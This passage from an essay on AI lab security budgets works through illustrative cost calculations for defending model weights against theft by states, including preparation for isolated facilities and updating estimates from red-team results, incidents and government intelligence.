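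Nevo suggests starting with small government-backed facilities that can run models but not pre-train them. Engineers could use these to test the technology and train staff before anyone pays for full-scale construction. The facilities could also house a model in an emergency if its importance becomes clear only after training. Nevo argues that having these tools doesn't in itself slow AI progress. That seems largely right, because the worst restrictions apply only once a lab starts using them, though preparing them takes engineers away from other work.

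The lab can value this kind of preparation as a real option. Suppose the lab has Restricted and could spend 300 now on designs, suppliers and staff vetting. If it were later warned that a state had made stealing its weights a top priority, this preparation would let it have Isolated two years sooner. After such a warning, the chance of a top-priority attempt is 50% a year. The table shows the expected total cost for each of those two years.

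| Loss from a theft | Restricted | Isolated | Yearly gain from Isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,400 | 5,500 | −1,100 |
| 100,000 | 40,400 | 19,000 | 21,400 |

If the lab counts only its own loss of 10,000, Isolated would make it 1,100 a year worse off even after a warning, so it would never use its preparation and preparing is worthless. If the loss is 100,000, having Isolated two years sooner gains 42,800. Preparation then pays if the chance of a warning is above 300 ÷ 42,800, or about 0.7%.

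This threshold is low enough to survive some fairly large changes to the assumptions:

- If a second theft in the two years would do no further harm, the gain falls to about 29,000 and the threshold rises to about 1%.
- If the lab would be warned about only one in ten such threats, the chance of the threat itself has to be above about 7%.
- If preparation costs ten times as much, the threshold is also about 7%.

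Preparation also needs upkeep. For example, Thiergart and colleagues propose that labs rescreen their most trusted staff every 13 months. If the lab had to spend the full 300 every year to stay ready, the chance of a warning would have to exceed 0.7% each year to justify the spending.

The example supports Nevo's case for government funding. A lab that considers only its own losses has no reason to prepare, but preparing would benefit the public even if a warning were very unlikely. The case is weaker if governments could respond to a warning in another way, such as moving the model to an existing military facility, but Nevo writes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the most capable states.

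### What should make a lab revise its budget

A lab should decide in advance what evidence would lead it to reconsider its budget. Otherwise, each new piece of evidence may restart an old argument. Gordon and colleagues note that a security chief has more reason to spend early than a finance chief does, because the security chief takes the blame for breaches. If both have agreed beforehand on what evidence would prompt a review, neither can easily dismiss that evidence when it is inconvenient.

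A lab can use red-team results to update its estimates of how likely attacks are to succeed. Suppose tests raise its estimate of a state service's chance of success against Restricted from 20% to 33%. The break-even attempt probability for moving from Hardened to Restricted rises from 7.5% to about 11%, because Restricted now offers less protection for its price. With external harm included, the break-even for moving from Restricted to Isolated falls from 24% to about 13%. A bad test result can therefore justify spending either less or more, depending on which package the lab was considering.

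Nevo proposes testing defences against states with quarterly exercises led by US intelligence and military hackers, who would use unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' credentials. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts and leaders, who ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses a conflict of interest, as three of its authors work for a company that sells such tests.

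**Incidents and near misses** can reveal both probabilities. An intrusion that the lab stops is evidence that someone is trying, and the number of defences the intruder got past helps show how close the attempt came to succeeding. The lab's first adviser puts the chance of a serious attempt this year at 10%, and the second puts it at 30%. If the lab was equally confident in both, one detected attempt would raise its confidence in the second to 75%. If it started with only 20% confidence in the second, the attempt would raise that to 43%. That is enough to move the lab from Hardened to Restricted, because Restricted is the better buy when confidence in the second adviser is above about 34%.

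Because serious attempts are rare at any one lab, reports from other labs are especially useful. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked sharing threat intelligence and incident reports second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. A near miss at one lab may reveal a method that would also work at others, or a thief who is looking for any frontier model.

**New model capabilities** can change both the loss from a theft and the chance of an attempt. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, according to ProtoThema. Officials described the risk as neither immediate nor widespread. But foreign intelligence services may already be storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, and a model that could help them read it would be worth much more to them. In the earlier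 deterrence example, a state service attacks Restricted once it values the weights above 7,500, and a single new ability could raise their value past that threshold.

Capability has the advantage that the lab can anticipate it. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027* reports that the company's recent training delay followed concern about models' ability to find and exploit software flaws, rather than a breach. But if a defence takes two years to build, the lab has to act on a forecast of its models' capabilities, because test results for a finished model would arrive too late. The lab can also justify spending less if another company publishes an equally capable model for anyone to download, because its own weights then become much less attractive to steal.

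**Intelligence from government** is the most direct evidence about whether a state intends to attack. Brianna Rosen, the former White House official, argues that labs would benefit from classified threat assessments, according to Free Press Journal. If a credible report raised a lab's estimate of the chance of a top-priority attempt from 1% to 10%, the estimate would pass the 7.2% at which Isolated breaks even when external harm is included. Officials may be unable to share such a report unless the lab already has staff with security clearances. Nevo therefore recommends faster clearances for key employees, along with regular and emergency reports on threats to AI systems.

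### Why a quiet year is weak evidence

In the earlier calculation, which assumed the lab would notice every attempt, one quiet year lowered the lab's confidence in the more worried adviser from 50% to 44%. The table shows how much weaker the evidence from a quiet year is if the lab misses some attempts. It keeps the advisers' estimates the same from year to year.

| Share of attempts the lab detects | Confidence in the more worried adviser after one quiet year | Quiet years before Hardened becomes the better buy |
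|---|---|---|
| 100% | 44% | 3 |
| 50% | 47% | 7 |
| 20% | 49% | 17 |

If the lab detects one attempt in five, it would need 17 years without detecting any to justify moving down from Restricted to Hardened. But the strength of the evidence from a single detected attempt doesn't depend on how many others the lab misses. The lab should therefore be much quicker to raise its budget after detecting an attempt than to cut it after a year of detecting none.

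A year without incidents may also result from the spending. Gordon and colleagues observe that companies can't directly see the savings from breaches they prevented. If a state service left the lab alone because Restricted made an attempt too expensive, cutting the budget to Hardened would give the service a reason to try.
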